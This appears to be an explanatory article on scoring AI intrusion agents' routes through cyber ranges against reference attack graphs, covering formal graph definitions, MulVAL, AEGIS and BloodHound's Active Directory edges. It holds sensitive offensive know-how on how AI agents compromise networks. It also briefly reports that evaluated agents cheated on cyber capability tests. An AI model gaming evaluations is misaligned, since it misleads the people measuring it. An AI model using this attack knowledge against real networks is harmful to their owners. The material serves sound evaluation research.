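# Scoring the routes AI intrusion agents take against reference attack graphs

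## Attack graphs and the scoring of routes

An intrusion agent is an AI system that issues commands by itself to break into a computer network and move through it. AI developers and government institutes measure how far such agents can get by letting them attack test networks, also called cyber ranges. Engineers build these networks for the purpose, so they know the weaknesses. Most tests produce a success rate or a count of completed steps. But someone who knows a network's weaknesses can also map the routes through it and check which one the agent took. This map is an attack graph, a directed graph whose nodes are states or privileges an attacker can reach and whose edges are the attack steps between them. When evaluators score an agent's route against a test network's attack graph, that graph is their reference graph.

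### What the usual scores leave out

An intrusion agent is usually a language model with a small program around it. Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *On the Feasibility of Using LLMs to Autonomously Execute Multi-host Network Attacks*, describe the loop. The model writes a command, a second program runs it on a computer with access to the network, and the model reads the output, revises its picture of the network and writes the next command. In their tests, it starts with only a goal and a range of addresses. The test networks are simpler than a well-defended company's. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a comparison of models by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes cyber ranges in which experts have arranged hosts, services and vulnerabilities into chains of steps, with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm.

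The main result reported is usually some form of success rate. *CyberPersistBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents can install themselves on a target and stay there, gives each agent three attempts at a task. On that basis, GPT-5.6-sol solved 86 of 203 tasks in one of its two set-ups. The benchmark also reports a rate for each of six levels, and the same agent's rate fell from 74.9% at the first level to 44.8% at the last. For long attacks, evaluators tend to count steps. AISI reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview finished the 32-step chain on The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, which implies about 18 steps in each of the seven unfinished attempts. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the 32 steps into nine milestones for the same network.

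Such figures measure how far an agent got but show little about the route it took. AISI plots steps completed against tokens used (the units of text a model reads and writes), but warns that these curves do not show whether an agent stalled because it could not perform a particular step or because it could not maintain a long plan. A recorded success also does not guarantee that the agent attacked the network in the intended way. In July 2026, AISI announced that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

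Two legitimate successes can also take different routes. One agent may reach a database through a mail server in seven commands, while another reaches it through a web server in nine. Both count as successes, and if each attack has three steps, both get the same step count. A step count also depends on a list of steps that someone wrote beforehand, which can favour one route when the network has several. If the list is "web server, file server, database", the agent that went through the mail server scores one out of three, even though it got the data.

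In *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, a review of AI systems for penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses), Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that pass or fail no longer describes what agents can do. They collect the measures that other researchers have added: progress towards milestones, tokens, time, number of steps, and how often an agent backs out of a line of attack. The measures of effort are useful for comparing two agents on one network, but they do not show whether either agent did well, because forty commands may be close to the minimum on one network and four times the minimum on another. To judge that, an evaluator has to work out what the network allowed.

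### Origins in network defence

Wachter's survey *Graph Models for Cybersecurity* (2023), which classifies 70 named varieties of attack graph, dates their introduction to the 1990s and their spread to the early 2000s. Their inventors wanted to protect networks. Scanning tools of the time listed each machine's weaknesses but gave administrators little indication of how an intruder might combine several minor ones into a serious attack. In 1998, Phillips and Swiler's *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis* proposed combining a description of the network, a library of known attack steps and a profile of the attacker into one graph. Any path in this graph is a possible attack, including attacks nobody had yet carried out. Phillips and Swiler credit the basic idea to Fred Cohen, who worked with them at Sandia National Laboratories, and acknowledge a closely related model, the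 "privilege graph", which Marc Dacier and colleagues developed independently.

For some years, specialists continued to draw attack graphs by hand. In *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, Jha, Sheyner and Wing mention "gigantic" graphs that red teams, the groups organisations hire to attack their own systems, drew by hand. In *Automated generation and analysis of attack graphs*, Sheyner, Haines and colleagues (2002) considered this impractical for graphs of more than about a hundred nodes and generated them with a model checker, a program that searches a system's possible states for violations of a stated rule.

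### The formal definition

The 2002 paper also supplied a definition that evaluators of AI agents still use. In the text that Longstaff and Wing (2004), in *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project*, reprinted, an attack graph is a tuple of four sets. With the letter A for the actions, as Singer and colleagues write it, the tuple is

G = (S, A, S₀, Sₛ)

Here S is the set of states, and A ⊆ S × S is the set of edges. The pair (s, s′) belongs to A if a single attack step takes the attacker from s to s′. S₀ contains the initial states, in which the attacker may begin, and Sₛ contains the goal states, in which the attacker has achieved the objective. An attack is a sequence of states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ that begins in S₀, ends in Sₛ, and follows an edge in A at each step. The edges it follows make up a route.

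Singer and colleagues changed the definition so that an attack succeeds fully only if the sequence passes through every goal state, because some of their networks hold dozens of databases and the agent has to empty them all. The two definitions are equivalent when there is only one goal.

Edges can carry numbers. Phillips and Swiler allowed a probability of success, an average time, or a cost in effort. The cost of a route R is the sum over its edges,

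c(R) = Σ c(e), for all edges e in R,

and any standard shortest-path algorithm will find the cheapest route. Probabilities fit the same scheme if the steps succeed or fail independently: their product along a route is the chance that the whole route succeeds, and since the logarithm turns a product into a sum, the likeliest route is the one with the smallest total of −log p(e).

### A small example

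An example network has six machines. The attacker starts outside it, at O, and wants to reach the database D. The machines between O and D are a web server W, a mail server M, a file server F, a backup server B and a workstation K. Eight attack steps are possible, and each is weighted by the number of commands it takes.

| Step | Cost in commands |
|---|---|
| O to W | 3 |
| O to M | 2 |
| W to F | 2 |
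| W to B | 3 |
| M to K | 3 |
| K to F | 1 |
| K to D | 2 |
| F to D | 4 |

O is the only initial state and D is the only goal state. No step leads onward from the backup server, B, so it is a dead end, which is a position the attacker can reach but from which no new step leads towards the goal. That leaves three routes from O to D.

| Route | Costs of its steps | Total |
|---|---|---|
| O-M-K-D | 2 + 3 + 2 | 7 |
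| O-W-F-D | 3 + 2 + 4 | 9 |
| O-M-K-F-D | 2 + 3 + 1 + 4 | 10 |

Of the eight edges, only the one from W to B is not on any route. The routes O-M-K-D and O-W-F-D both have three steps, so counting steps does not distinguish them, although one takes two more commands than the other.

### Whole states and single privileges

The example treats a node as one machine that the attacker controls. This simplifies the 2002 definition, in which a node is a state of the entire network: the attacker's privileges on every host, which hosts trust each other, and whether an alarm has gone off. Wachter calls these state-enumeration graphs and contrasts them with dependency graphs, where a node is a single condition, such as "the attacker controls the mail server", and the edges show which conditions make others possible.

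Even this example has 26 reachable states, ten of which include the database, if a state is the full list of machines the attacker holds at a given moment. The graph of single privileges has only seven nodes. An agent that has taken W, M and K occupies one node of the state graph, "O, W, M and K", but four nodes of the privilege graph. The state graph therefore records order and detours, while the privilege graph shows each attack step only once and is small enough to read.

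Compactness depends on what *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* calls monotonicity, the assumption that nothing the attacker does ever takes away his ability to do something else. The paper defends this as reasonable in many situations, and it often is, since an intruder who breaks into a second machine normally keeps access to the first. The assumption fails when an attack step crashes a service that a later step needs, or when a break-in at M alerts an administrator who then shuts down W. A graph of whole states can represent such events, but in the seven-node graph the edge from O to W remains even after they happen.

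In a graph of single facts, one step may require several facts together. The same paper gives the case of copying files from one machine to another, which has four preconditions, including a trust relationship and a network connection between the machines. A route through such a graph may branch and rejoin, so it is safer to think of a route as a set of steps than as a line. In the example, every step needs a foothold on just one machine, so the routes are lines.

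Defenders and evaluators also want different things from the graph. Sheyner and colleagues generate "succinct" graphs, which keep only states from which the attacker can still reach the goal. Applied to the seven-node graph, that rule would delete B. (It would not delete B from the graph of whole states, because an attacker who holds B still holds W and can go on from there to F.) The deletion is harmless to a defender of the database, but a reference graph for evaluators should keep its dead ends. Without B, commands that an agent runs on the backup server would correspond to nothing in the graph, and a wrong turn into a real machine would look the same as a command that could never have worked.

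### What a route score might answer

An evaluator can use the attack graph to score a logged route on several criteria, and a route that scores well on one may score badly on another.

An agent that took the route O-W-F-D used 9 commands where 7 would have been enough. How much that difference should count depends on how accurately the evaluator knows the edge weights and on what the weights measure. Phillips and Swiler expected edge weights to be rough estimates, so they preferred to look at all routes close to the optimum. With a margin of two commands, O-M-K-D and O-W-F-D would both pass and O-M-K-F-D would not. The 2002 paper's worked example, which has two target hosts and invented detection probabilities, shows why the choice of measure matters. An intruder who wants to stay unnoticed does best to break into the other host first and attack the database host from there, because the alarm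 system does not watch the traffic between the two. That route has the lowest risk of detection, though it could take more commands than a direct attack.

An agent may find a low-weight route by luck, so one can also ask whether it chose sensibly. Suppose an agent always takes the lowest-weight step open to it. From O it picks M, which has a weight of 2, over W, which has a weight of 3. It goes on to K, where it picks the file server, with a weight of 1, over the database, with a weight of 2. The last step then has a weight of 4, which makes this the route with the highest total weight of the three. Whether going to the file server was a mistake depends on what the agent could see. If it already knew at K that the database was within reach, the decision was poor. If it had found only the file server, going there was reasonable, and the extra weight resulted from not having the map. Defenders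 ran into the same problem in the 1990s. Dacier's group modelled an attacker who does not know the whole graph and calculated the average effort he would need. Phillips and Swiler report that experiments with this model favoured average effort over the single shortest path as a measure of security, although the researchers could not always compute it, even for fairly small graphs.

An agent can also spend effort that contributes nothing to its successful route. For example, it might break into W, move to B, find nothing there, overlook F, return to the start and succeed by O-M-K-D. The successful route takes 7 commands, but the whole attack took 3 + 3 + 7 = 13, so a score based only on the final route would miss almost half of them. Real logs will also include failed attempts and repetitions. This extra effort isn't necessarily all waste, since an agent without a map has to explore, and whoever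 designs the score has to decide how much exploration to allow without penalty.

The last question is whether the agent found the other routes, over one run or many. If a test finds only O-M-K-D and the network's owner closes the step from K to D, an attacker can still reach the database through the file server, from either the workstation or the web server. No single step is on all three routes, so the owner must close at least two, and needs to know all three routes to choose them well. This question applies only to networks with more than one successful route, and most of the ten test networks that Singer and colleagues built have just one.

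## Generating a reference graph and the limits of enumeration

The example network's graph is small enough to draw by hand, but a test network with dozens of machines usually needs another method. Evaluators can work from the builders' solution, write an attack tree before anyone builds the network, use a program to derive the graph from configuration data, or give an AI agent full access and let it find attack steps by carrying them out.

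Each method can omit steps that work, which inflates an agent's score, or include steps that fail, which lowers it. If the graph of the example network lacked the step from K to D, the optimal route would have a total weight of 9, and an agent that took O-M-K-D, with a total weight of 7, would appear to beat the optimum. If the graph included a step from W to D that had a weight of 1 but failed in practice, the optimum would fall to 4 and the same agent would look inefficient.

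### Hand-drawn graphs and attack trees

The builders of a test network choose its weaknesses, so they can write down at least one route without searching for it. MHBench, a set of ten test networks by Singer and colleagues, has hand-made graphs of this kind. Larger networks take more work. *AEGIS* (Tung, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts took up to 30 person-months to prepare two attack paths for a three-day scenario in CIDeX 2025, a large cyber defence exercise in Singapore. That figure includes finding attacks that work and setting up the tools to run them, so drawing a graph alone would take less.

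Builders also don't know everything about their own network. Before the exercise, an automated search of the CIDeX network found open ports, default credentials and permissive firewall rules that nobody had intended. Any of these could add an edge that is missing from a graph based on the builders' plan.

An attack tree puts the attacker's goal at the root and splits it into subgoals, down to single actions at the leaves. Irregular, a company that tests the cyber capabilities of AI models, bases its private benchmark *CyScenarioBench* on such trees. The designers study real incidents, extract the attackers' decisions and constraints, and write these up as trees before building new environments to match. They annotate each node with the capabilities it requires and what it needs from the environment. The benchmark tests single tasks, one branch of a tree, or a full campaign with several possible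 paths.

Of the benchmarks discussed so far, Irregular's comes closest to having an announced route score. Its metrics include "divergence from optimal decision policies" and the frequency of impossible state transitions. Calculating the first requires an optimal policy, and calculating the second requires a list of possible transitions. Irregular has published neither its trees nor any scores, and its description, a working draft, does not explain how it finds the optimal policy. The company has a good reason for keeping the scenarios private, which is to prevent solutions from leaking into training data, but this leaves outsiders unable to check the reference.

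Another risk of starting from a tree is that it may omit steps made possible by the misconfigurations and legacy systems that Irregular adds to its environments for realism. Trees also repeat nodes. In a tree for the example network, the workstation K would appear twice, once on the direct route to D and once on the route to D through F. Tayouri, Baum and colleagues (2022) add in *A Survey of MulVAL Extensions and Their Attack Scenarios Coverage* that a change near the root can force changes throughout the tree.

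### Finding the steps by execution

AEGIS, the system that Tung and colleagues built at a test centre of the Singapore Armed Forces, replaces much of the experts' search with language models. The CIDeX network had 46 hosts in four compartments: 30 Windows clients, seven Windows servers, four Linux servers and five network appliances. The researchers first tried two existing AI agents that had no inside knowledge of the network, running each three times. One agent never got into any machine, and the other got into one machine every time but never into a second.

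AEGIS begins with administrative access to every host. It lists the software on each machine and tests which machines can connect to which. Language models then search public sources for known weaknesses and published attack code, and suggest misconfigurations and ways to deceive users. Next, an agent tries each attack separately from a machine in the same compartment as the target, so that a blocked connection cannot make a working attack look broken. The agent has to create a file at a set place on the target, and the system uses its administrative access to check that the file exists instead of relying on the agent's report of success. Attacks that pass this check become the edges of an attack graph.

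The last stage joins these edges into a route. A state is the set of shells (command sessions) that the attacker holds, and each host can have a privileged and an unprivileged one. The 46 hosts therefore give 92 possible shells and 2⁹² possible states, about 5 × 10²⁷. An attack takes 10 to 20 minutes, so 72 to 144 attempts can run one after another in a day.

With so few attempts, AEGIS uses Monte Carlo tree search, which favours branches that have done well but still samples others. It selects an attack, executes it, updates its estimates of the steps that led there, and lists the attacks that the new state permits. AEGIS does not retry a failed attack from the same state, although a second attempt may succeed. This saves time for someone who needs one working route, but an evaluator who treated the search record as a complete graph would miss some real edges.

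The routes that Tung and colleagues chose for the exercise were short. One AEGIS scenario compromised three hosts and the other four, while two scenarios by human experts compromised 11 and 28. These host counts overstate the difference between the routes, because the human attackers first gained control of the whole domain and then spread to many machines at once, which AEGIS does not model. Depth, the longest chain of moves from the first foothold, was two and three in the AEGIS scenarios and four and one in the human ones. The experts also used more attacks that abuse a protocol's design, while AEGIS relies mostly on published vulnerabilities.

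Seventy-five participants in the exercise rated the AEGIS and human scenarios as equivalent on learning, engagement, believability and challenge. These ratings support using AEGIS for its intended purpose, writing training scenarios, but they do not measure how many of the network's routes it found. The comparison with the two earlier agents also does not isolate the value of full access, because those agents ran on a different language model and lacked most of AEGIS's supporting programs.

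The intermediate graph of tested attacks is more useful for scoring agents than the finished routes. Each edge is an attack that has worked at least once on its own, though it may fail as part of a chain. A missing edge is only weak evidence that no attack would work there.

### Enumerating every state

A graph generated from configuration data can be guaranteed to include every route the model allows, which neither experts nor a sampled search can ensure. Sheyner and colleagues' 2002 method describes the network as a list of facts and each attack step by its preconditions and effects. The program computes every state the attacker can reach and discards those that cannot lead to the goal. The paper, which Longstaff and Wing reprinted, proves that the result contains every attack the model allows and no others.

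The same text gives results for two models, a small one and an enlarged one. The host counts here include the attacker's own machine.

| | Small model | Enlarged model |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts | 3 | 5 |
| Kinds of attack step | 4 | 8 |
| Bits needed to describe a state | 91 | 229 |
| Reachable states | 101 | 6,190 |
| Run time | about 5 seconds | 2 hours |

Adding two hosts, four kinds of attack step, extra vulnerabilities and more flexible firewall settings multiplied the reachable states by 61 and the run time by about 1,440. The finished graph had 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges. Model checking took only five minutes of the two hours. The researchers blamed the rest on their graph-building procedure, which they were still improving, so not all of the delay was inherent in the method. Modern hardware would also be much faster than their one-gigahertz computer.

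The underlying problem is the number of states, which faster software does not reduce. If an attacker can either hold or lack each of 40 privileges, there are 2⁴⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 trillion. A program that examined a million states per second would need almost 13 days, and each additional privilege would double the time.

How close a network comes to this worst case depends on its layout. If the 40 privileges form a chain in which each opens only the next, the attacker can be in only 41 states. If all 40 are open to attack from the start, the attacker can reach every combination. The small 2002 model was far from the worst case, with 101 reachable states out of a possible 2⁹¹. But realistic test networks give an attacker choices, and the number of states multiplies wherever the attacker can gain several privileges independently.

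### Deriving facts instead of states

Most of those states differ only in which privileges the attacker has already gained. Under the monotonicity assumption, a program can ignore these combinations and record only which privileges the attacker can obtain and which steps provide them.

*Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* does this in rounds. The program starts with the facts that hold before the attack and applies every step whose preconditions they meet. It adds the new facts and repeats until a round adds nothing. On the example network, the first round gives W and M, the second gives F, B and K, and the third gives D and records the second way into F, from K. By then the program has found all eight steps without listing any of the 26 states. For the enlarged model of 2002, the paper calculates that at most 229 nodes would replace the 5,948.

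The paper acknowledges that some attacks do use something up. An attacker who forwards traffic through an intermediate machine occupies a port there that he may need for another target. According to the paper, a clever attacker can switch back and forth between the two targets. Another attack stops the service it exploits, but it also gives the attacker full control of the machine, so he can usually restart the service. These answers are good enough for a defender who asks whether a route exists, but not for an evaluator who counts commands, because no edge weight includes the commands for switching and restarting.

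The best-known program of this kind is MulVAL. Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel (2005), in *MulVAL*, designed it to take in published vulnerability data automatically and to handle networks with thousands of machines. It expresses both the network and the attack steps in Datalog, a language of facts and rules. Stan, Bitton and colleagues (2019), in *Extending Attack Graphs to Represent Cyber-Attacks in Communication Protocols*, give this rule as an example:

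```
canAccessHost(H) :-
    logInService(H, Protocol, Port),
    netAccess(H, Protocol, Port).
```

The first line is the conclusion that the attacker can access host H. A capital letter marks a variable, so H can stand for any host. ":-" means "if". The second line requires H to run a login service on some protocol and port, and the comma at its end means "and". The third line requires the attacker to have network access to H on the same protocol and port. Because both lines use the same variable names, a login service on one port and an open connection to another do not satisfy the rule.

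Applying the rule to the file server F requires one fact about F's login service and another about the attacker's connection to it. A scan of F provides the first. The second may be derived by another rule, such as one that gives the attacker a connection to F once he controls K. In the resulting graph, a node for a rule application holds only if all of its inputs hold, while a node for a derived fact holds if at least one of the rule applications leading to it does. The attacker can therefore reach F from either W or K, but each route has its own requirements.

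No rule removes a fact, and MulVAL derives each fact only once. In a network of 40 hosts, the rule above can produce at most 40 conclusions, whereas state enumeration might have to consider 1.1 trillion combinations. *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation* (Ou, Boyer and McQueen, 2006) states that the size of such a graph is always polynomial in the size of the network. Tayouri and colleagues put MulVAL's growth between N² and N³, so doubling the size of the network multiplies the work by four to eight. *Attack Graph Obfuscation* (Polad, Puzis and Shapira, 2019) reports that MulVAL runs efficiently in practice on scenarios with thousands of hosts.

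### Completeness relative to the rules

A generated graph is complete only with respect to its rules and input data. Stan and colleagues note that MulVAL's standard rules cover software vulnerabilities but not weaknesses in network protocols, so it misses well-known attacks in which one machine impersonates another on a local network. The rules also don't cover wireless connections or the shared cables used by industrial equipment. An agent that took one of these routes would succeed by steps that are not in the reference graph.

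Researchers have filled some of these gaps. Tayouri and colleagues found 938 publications that mention MulVAL and compiled the rules that 38 of them added into one list. More rules make a missing edge less likely, but a test network may still contain a weakness that no rule describes. Intrusion agents are especially likely to expose such gaps, since evaluators test them partly to find out whether they can do something unexpected.

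Input data cause errors too. A scanner may report a vulnerable version of a program on a machine where a local setting makes the attack fail. MulVAL would still add the edge, since it does not test whether attacks work. BloodHound, which maps permissions in Microsoft directory networks, also builds its graph from collected data. In *An Annotated Review of Past Papers on Attack Graphs*, Lippmann and Ingols (2005) listed collecting accurate data as an open problem, along with scale and determining which machines can reach which. Wachter judged in 2023 that these problems remained partly unresolved. The owners of a test network can collect accurate data more easily than most, because they can inspect every machine and firewall.

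Rule-based generation and execution tend to err in opposite directions, so an evaluator can use one to check the other. Rules can propose a large set of edges, and an agent with full access can then try each one separately. This removes many false edges, and the time it takes grows with the number of edges instead of the number of states. At 15 minutes per attempt, 500 edges would take about five days on one copy of the network. A person would still need to review each failed attempt, because the edge may be real and the agent may have failed to exploit it.

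### Small graphs with millions of routes

A compact graph can still contain too many routes to list. Suppose a graph has a start, a goal and ten hosts, with edges from the start to every host and the goal, and from every host to every other host and the goal. That makes 10 + 1 + 90 + 10 = 111 edges. A loop-free route visits k of the ten hosts in some order, so there are 10!/(10 − k)! routes for each k.

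| Hosts visited on the way | Routes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 90 |
| 3 | 720 |
| 4 | 5,040 |
| 5 | 30,240 |
| 6 | 151,200 |
| 7 | 604,800 |
| 8 | 1,814,400 |
| 9 | 3,628,800 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 |
| Total | 9,864,101 |

An eleventh host would add only 22 edges but raise the total to 108,505,112 routes. Full connection is an extreme case, but office computers in the same compartment can often reach one another, and the CIDeX network had 30 client machines.

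Nearly three quarters of the routes pass through nine or ten hosts, which no sensible attacker would do when a single step reaches the goal. *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* calls an attack minimal if removing any step would leave a later step without its preconditions. All 9,864,101 routes meet this definition, because each step provides the foothold for the next one. A minimal attack can therefore be much longer than the shortest attack, and testing for minimality does not exclude the long routes.

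A shortest-path algorithm can find the lowest-weight route without listing every route, and with 12 nodes and 111 edges it finishes almost instantly. The number of routes becomes a problem when an evaluator wants to know what share of them an agent found, because most of the routes in the denominator are long detours.

### Steps that need two things at once

Shortest-path algorithms assume that each step needs only one foothold. Suppose the example network had a further step that required control of both the workstation K and the file server F. The shortest route to K is O-M-K, which takes 2 + 3 = 5 commands, and the shortest route to F is O-W-F, which takes 3 + 2 = 5. Following both routes takes 10 commands. But an attacker who reaches K and continues from there to F controls both machines after 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 commands. An algorithm that kept only the shortest route to each machine would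 miss this plan, because its route to F takes 6 commands from the start instead of 5.

A method that *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* proposes for finding short attacks would make this mistake. It works back from the goal and, for each fact it needs, picks the step that can establish that fact in the earliest round. Both K and F first become available in round two, K through M and F through W. The method therefore returns four steps that take 10 commands, although three steps taking 6 would have been enough. Its attack is short only in the sense that several steps could run in parallel. The paper warns that simple greedy searches for attacks that take little effort may not find the best one.

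Polad and colleagues define a route as a set that contains the goal, an attack step for every privilege in the set, and all the prerequisites of each of those steps. The route's cost is the sum over the vulnerabilities in the set. This handles shared steps correctly because a set contains each member only once, so if an attacker needs the mail server for two purposes, the cost of compromising it is counted once.

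This definition specifies the route that takes the least effort, but finding that route can be very hard. Suppose the last step requires ten passwords, each machine stores some of them, and every break-in takes the same effort. The easiest attack then breaks into the smallest group of machines that together hold all ten passwords. Finding that group is the minimum cover problem, which is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with its size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The attacker in this example never loses anything, so monotonicity does not remove the difficulty.

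Automated planning research calls a problem delete-free if no action deletes a fact. Finding a plan for such a problem is easy, and the rounds described above do so, but finding an optimal plan is NP-hard in general. Part of the attack-graph literature attributes this result to the wrong proof. *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* credits Sheyner and colleagues with showing that finding the smallest attack is NP-complete. The proof in the text that Longstaff and Wing reprinted concerns the defender's problem of finding the smallest set of attack steps to block, although it too relies on minimum cover.

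NP-hardness describes the worst case, and many test networks will be much easier. If only a few steps have joint preconditions, a program can try the possible ways to combine them. Polad and colleagues used a planning program to compute optimal routes in experiments on a real company network. An evaluator should check whether the program proved its answer optimal or stopped with the best answer it had.

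### Scoring without the full set of routes

When there are too many routes to list, an evaluator can list only those with the lowest total weight. Standard algorithms find the k lowest-weight routes in a graph where each step needs only one foothold, but the cutoff at k can be arbitrary. If every step in the ten-host network has the same weight, 101 routes have at most three steps, so a list of 100 omits one route that ties with 89 on the list. A limit on total weight, such as the margin Phillips and Swiler allowed around the optimum, avoids this. An agent that found 20 of the 101 routes within a three-step limit would have covered about a fifth of them, but only about 0.0002% of all 9,864,101 routes.

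Bounds help when the list is manageable but the optimum is too hard to compute. For K and F together, the optimum is at least 5 commands, the number needed for the more demanding machine alone. It is at most 10, because the attacker can carry out the two separate plans one after the other. If an agent obtains both machines with 9 commands, the upper bound drops to 9, and the evaluator can report that the agent used between 1 and 1.8 times the minimum. The true optimum is 6, so the actual ratio is 1.5. If two agents ran on different networks and their ranges overlap, the evaluator cannot rank them with confidence, but agents on the same network can still be compared directly by the number of commands they used.

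An evaluator can also shorten the computation by generating only part of the graph, such as the area around the goal or the routes up to a certain length. A step outside that part may still be valid, so the score should treat it as unknown, not as a mistake. If its steps work, the route with the lowest total weight in the partial graph gives an upper bound on the optimal weight. It doesn't give a lower bound, because a route with a lower weight may run through the part that wasn't generated.

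The simplest substitute for a proven optimum is the best known route, whether it came from the builders, an automated search or an earlier agent. It doesn't require a complete graph, but it can change. Suppose the builders of the example network knew only O-W-F-D, which takes 9 commands. An agent that took this route would get a perfect score. If a later agent found O-M-K-D, which takes 7, the first agent's result would change to two commands above the best known route, although its log had not changed. Evaluators who use such a reference therefore need to publish its date or version with each score, and recalculate old scores when someone finds a route that takes fewer commands.

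## BloodHound graphs of Active Directory as a reference

Evaluators can get much of a reference graph from existing software when a network uses Active Directory, Microsoft's widely used directory service for Windows. Active Directory keeps a record of every user account, computer and group, and administrators use it to control who can log in where and who can change what. The program BloodHound turns these records into a graph of how control over one account or machine leads to control over another.

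### Nodes, edges and shortest paths

BloodHound's collector runs from an account inside the network. It downloads the directory's lists of accounts, computers, groups and permissions, and queries individual computers to find out who is logged in. Ngo (2026), in *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening*, a doctoral thesis on defending such networks, describes the nodes of the resulting graph as entities such as accounts, computers and groups, and its edges as accesses, permissions or vulnerabilities. An edge from X to Y means that an attacker who controls X can use it to gain control of Y, or at least some of Y's rights. These are some of the common types:

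| Edge | From | To | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemberOf | account or group | group | the group's permissions |
| AdminTo | account or group | computer | administrator rights on the computer |
| HasSession | computer | account | a chance to steal the logged-in user's credentials |
| GenericAll | account or group | any object | full control of the object |
| GenericWrite | account or group | any object | the ability to change many of its settings |
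| WriteDacl | account or group | any object | the ability to grant new permissions over it |

HasSession is the least intuitive because it runs from the computer to the person. While someone is logged in, Windows keeps credential material on the computer, and an intruder who controls the computer may be able to steal it and act as that person. Ngo gives the example of a senior administrator signing in to a low-privileged computer, a common mistake that creates an edge from that computer to a powerful account.

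BloodHound has long kept its graph in Neo4j, a graph database with a query language called Cypher. If the example network were in such a database, this query would find a shortest route:

```
MATCH p = shortestPath((o {name: "O"})-[*]->(d {name: "D"}))
RETURN p
```

The parentheses enclose the start and the goal. The arrow with an asterisk stands for any number of edges, each followed in its own direction. The database searches outwards from O, one edge at a time, and stops when it reaches D. Two routes have three edges, O-M-K-D and O-W-F-D, and the query returns only one of them. A variant returns both, but neither version returns O-M-K-F-D, which has four edges.

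### How well the case for it holds up

The argument for using a BloodHound graph as a reference is that BloodHound generates it automatically, security professionals already use it, and it includes permissions people overlook.

The part about overlooked permissions has the strongest support. Permissions accumulate through years of small changes and through groups that belong to other groups, so nobody remembers them all. Ngo cites a survey in which about 70% of users had at least one path to the most sensitive accounts and resources on their network. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (Dos Santos, 2026) describes a test of an attack tool called NeuroSploit in the Game of Active Directory (GOAD), a deliberately vulnerable practice lab maintained by Orange Cyberdefense. BloodHound data showed that an ordinary user's account had GenericWrite over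 a server, and NeuroSploit used this to become administrator on it. Claude Opus 4.8, working without the tool, never tried that route. A reference graph based on the builders' plan could omit such a permission too.

Generating the graph automatically avoids months of expert work, but the collector records only what its account is allowed to see. An evaluator can build the reference by running the collector with full administrative rights. An agent that runs the same program from an ordinary account may collect a smaller graph of the same network.

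Ngo writes that attack-graph analysis has become standard practice in the industry since tools such as BloodHound automated data collection. This gives evaluators a shared set of edge types for describing routes on different networks. Wide use doesn't show that the graphs are complete enough for scoring, because a defender benefits from removing one dangerous permission even if the graph omits ten others. An evaluator using the same graph will misjudge every agent that uses the missing edges.

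### Hops and effort

BloodHound normally measures distance in edges, or hops, which vary widely in difficulty. A MemberOf edge takes no effort, because a member of a group already has its permissions. If an account belongs to a group, and that group belongs to a second group with full control of a server, the account is three hops from the server, but the attacker only has to act on the last hop. In the NeuroSploit study, one GenericAll edge took one change to a group's membership, while a GenericWrite edge over a server took four operations.

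The hop count also depends on what a graph's designer chose to make a node. *Thinking in Graphs* (Dos Santos, 2026) describes a broader graph than BloodHound's, with nodes for weaknesses, attack steps and stolen credentials as well as accounts and machines. Its main example is a path of eight nodes and seven hops. Five are attack steps, and the other three are a stolen secret, the account it opens and the final target. If only the attack steps were nodes, the same attack would have four hops.

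An evaluator can weight each step instead of counting hops. *Thinking in Graphs* assigns each step a detection weight of 1, 3 or 6 and uses a weighted search to find the route with the lowest total. The search returned a five-edge route with weights of 1, 3, 3, 6 and 3, for a total of 16. But the graph contains only five edges of the type the search could follow, so there was no other route to choose. The example shows how to calculate the total, but not that the quietest route would differ from the shortest one. BloodHound's data do not include the weights, so someone has to estimate them or measure them by carrying out each step on the test network.

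### Sessions that change after collection

Most permissions stay the same during a test, but HasSession edges last only while someone is logged in or has left credentials behind. Ngo criticises earlier defence models for treating the graph as static and gives the example of an administrator who uses one computer regularly and another only when needed. If BloodHound collects its data during one of the rare logins, the reference graph will contain an edge that may be gone when the agent arrives. Data collected an hour later will miss that edge, though an agent might use it the next day.

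This is a bigger problem on a company network than on a test network, where the builders decide when the simulated users are active. They can derive the session edges from that schedule instead of from a single collection, and label each edge with the times it exists. Ngo similarly models networks with a time on each edge and searches for the path by which an attacker would arrive earliest. The weight of such an edge includes waiting time. If an agent reaches a computer ten minutes into a run and the administrator logs in at thirty minutes, the agent has to wait twenty minutes or find another route, and a count of commands would not include that delay.

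### Steps the directory does not record

The directory records permissions, but not software flaws on servers, predictable passwords, or passwords left in files. *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (Happe and Cito, 2025), a study in which an agent attacked the GOAD lab, found that intrusion agents use all of these.

Their agent searched network folders that were open to guests and found a script containing a user's password. It recognised the credentials every time it analysed that file. In another file, a message between two users mentioned a word that could have been a password, but the agent did not recognise this. The agent also noticed that GOAD's users have names from *Game of Thrones* and guessed passwords to match. If an evaluator compared such a run with an ordinary BloodHound graph, the graph would not show how the agent obtained its account, so the scored route would begin in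 the middle of the attack.

Evaluators of a test network can add some of the missing edges by hand, because they know what the builders planted. A graph database accepts new types of node and edge, and *Thinking in Graphs* uses this to combine identity relationships like BloodHound's with software weaknesses and stolen credentials. A password in a file is easy to represent as an edge from the folder to the account it opens. A predictable password is harder, because the edge's weight is the number of guesses needed, which depends on the agent. Results for such an edge can vary, as the two GOAD studies show. Happe and Cito report that their agent tried and failed to crack the strong password of the service account sql_svc, while dos Santos lists an account of the same name as cracked and does not discuss the difference.

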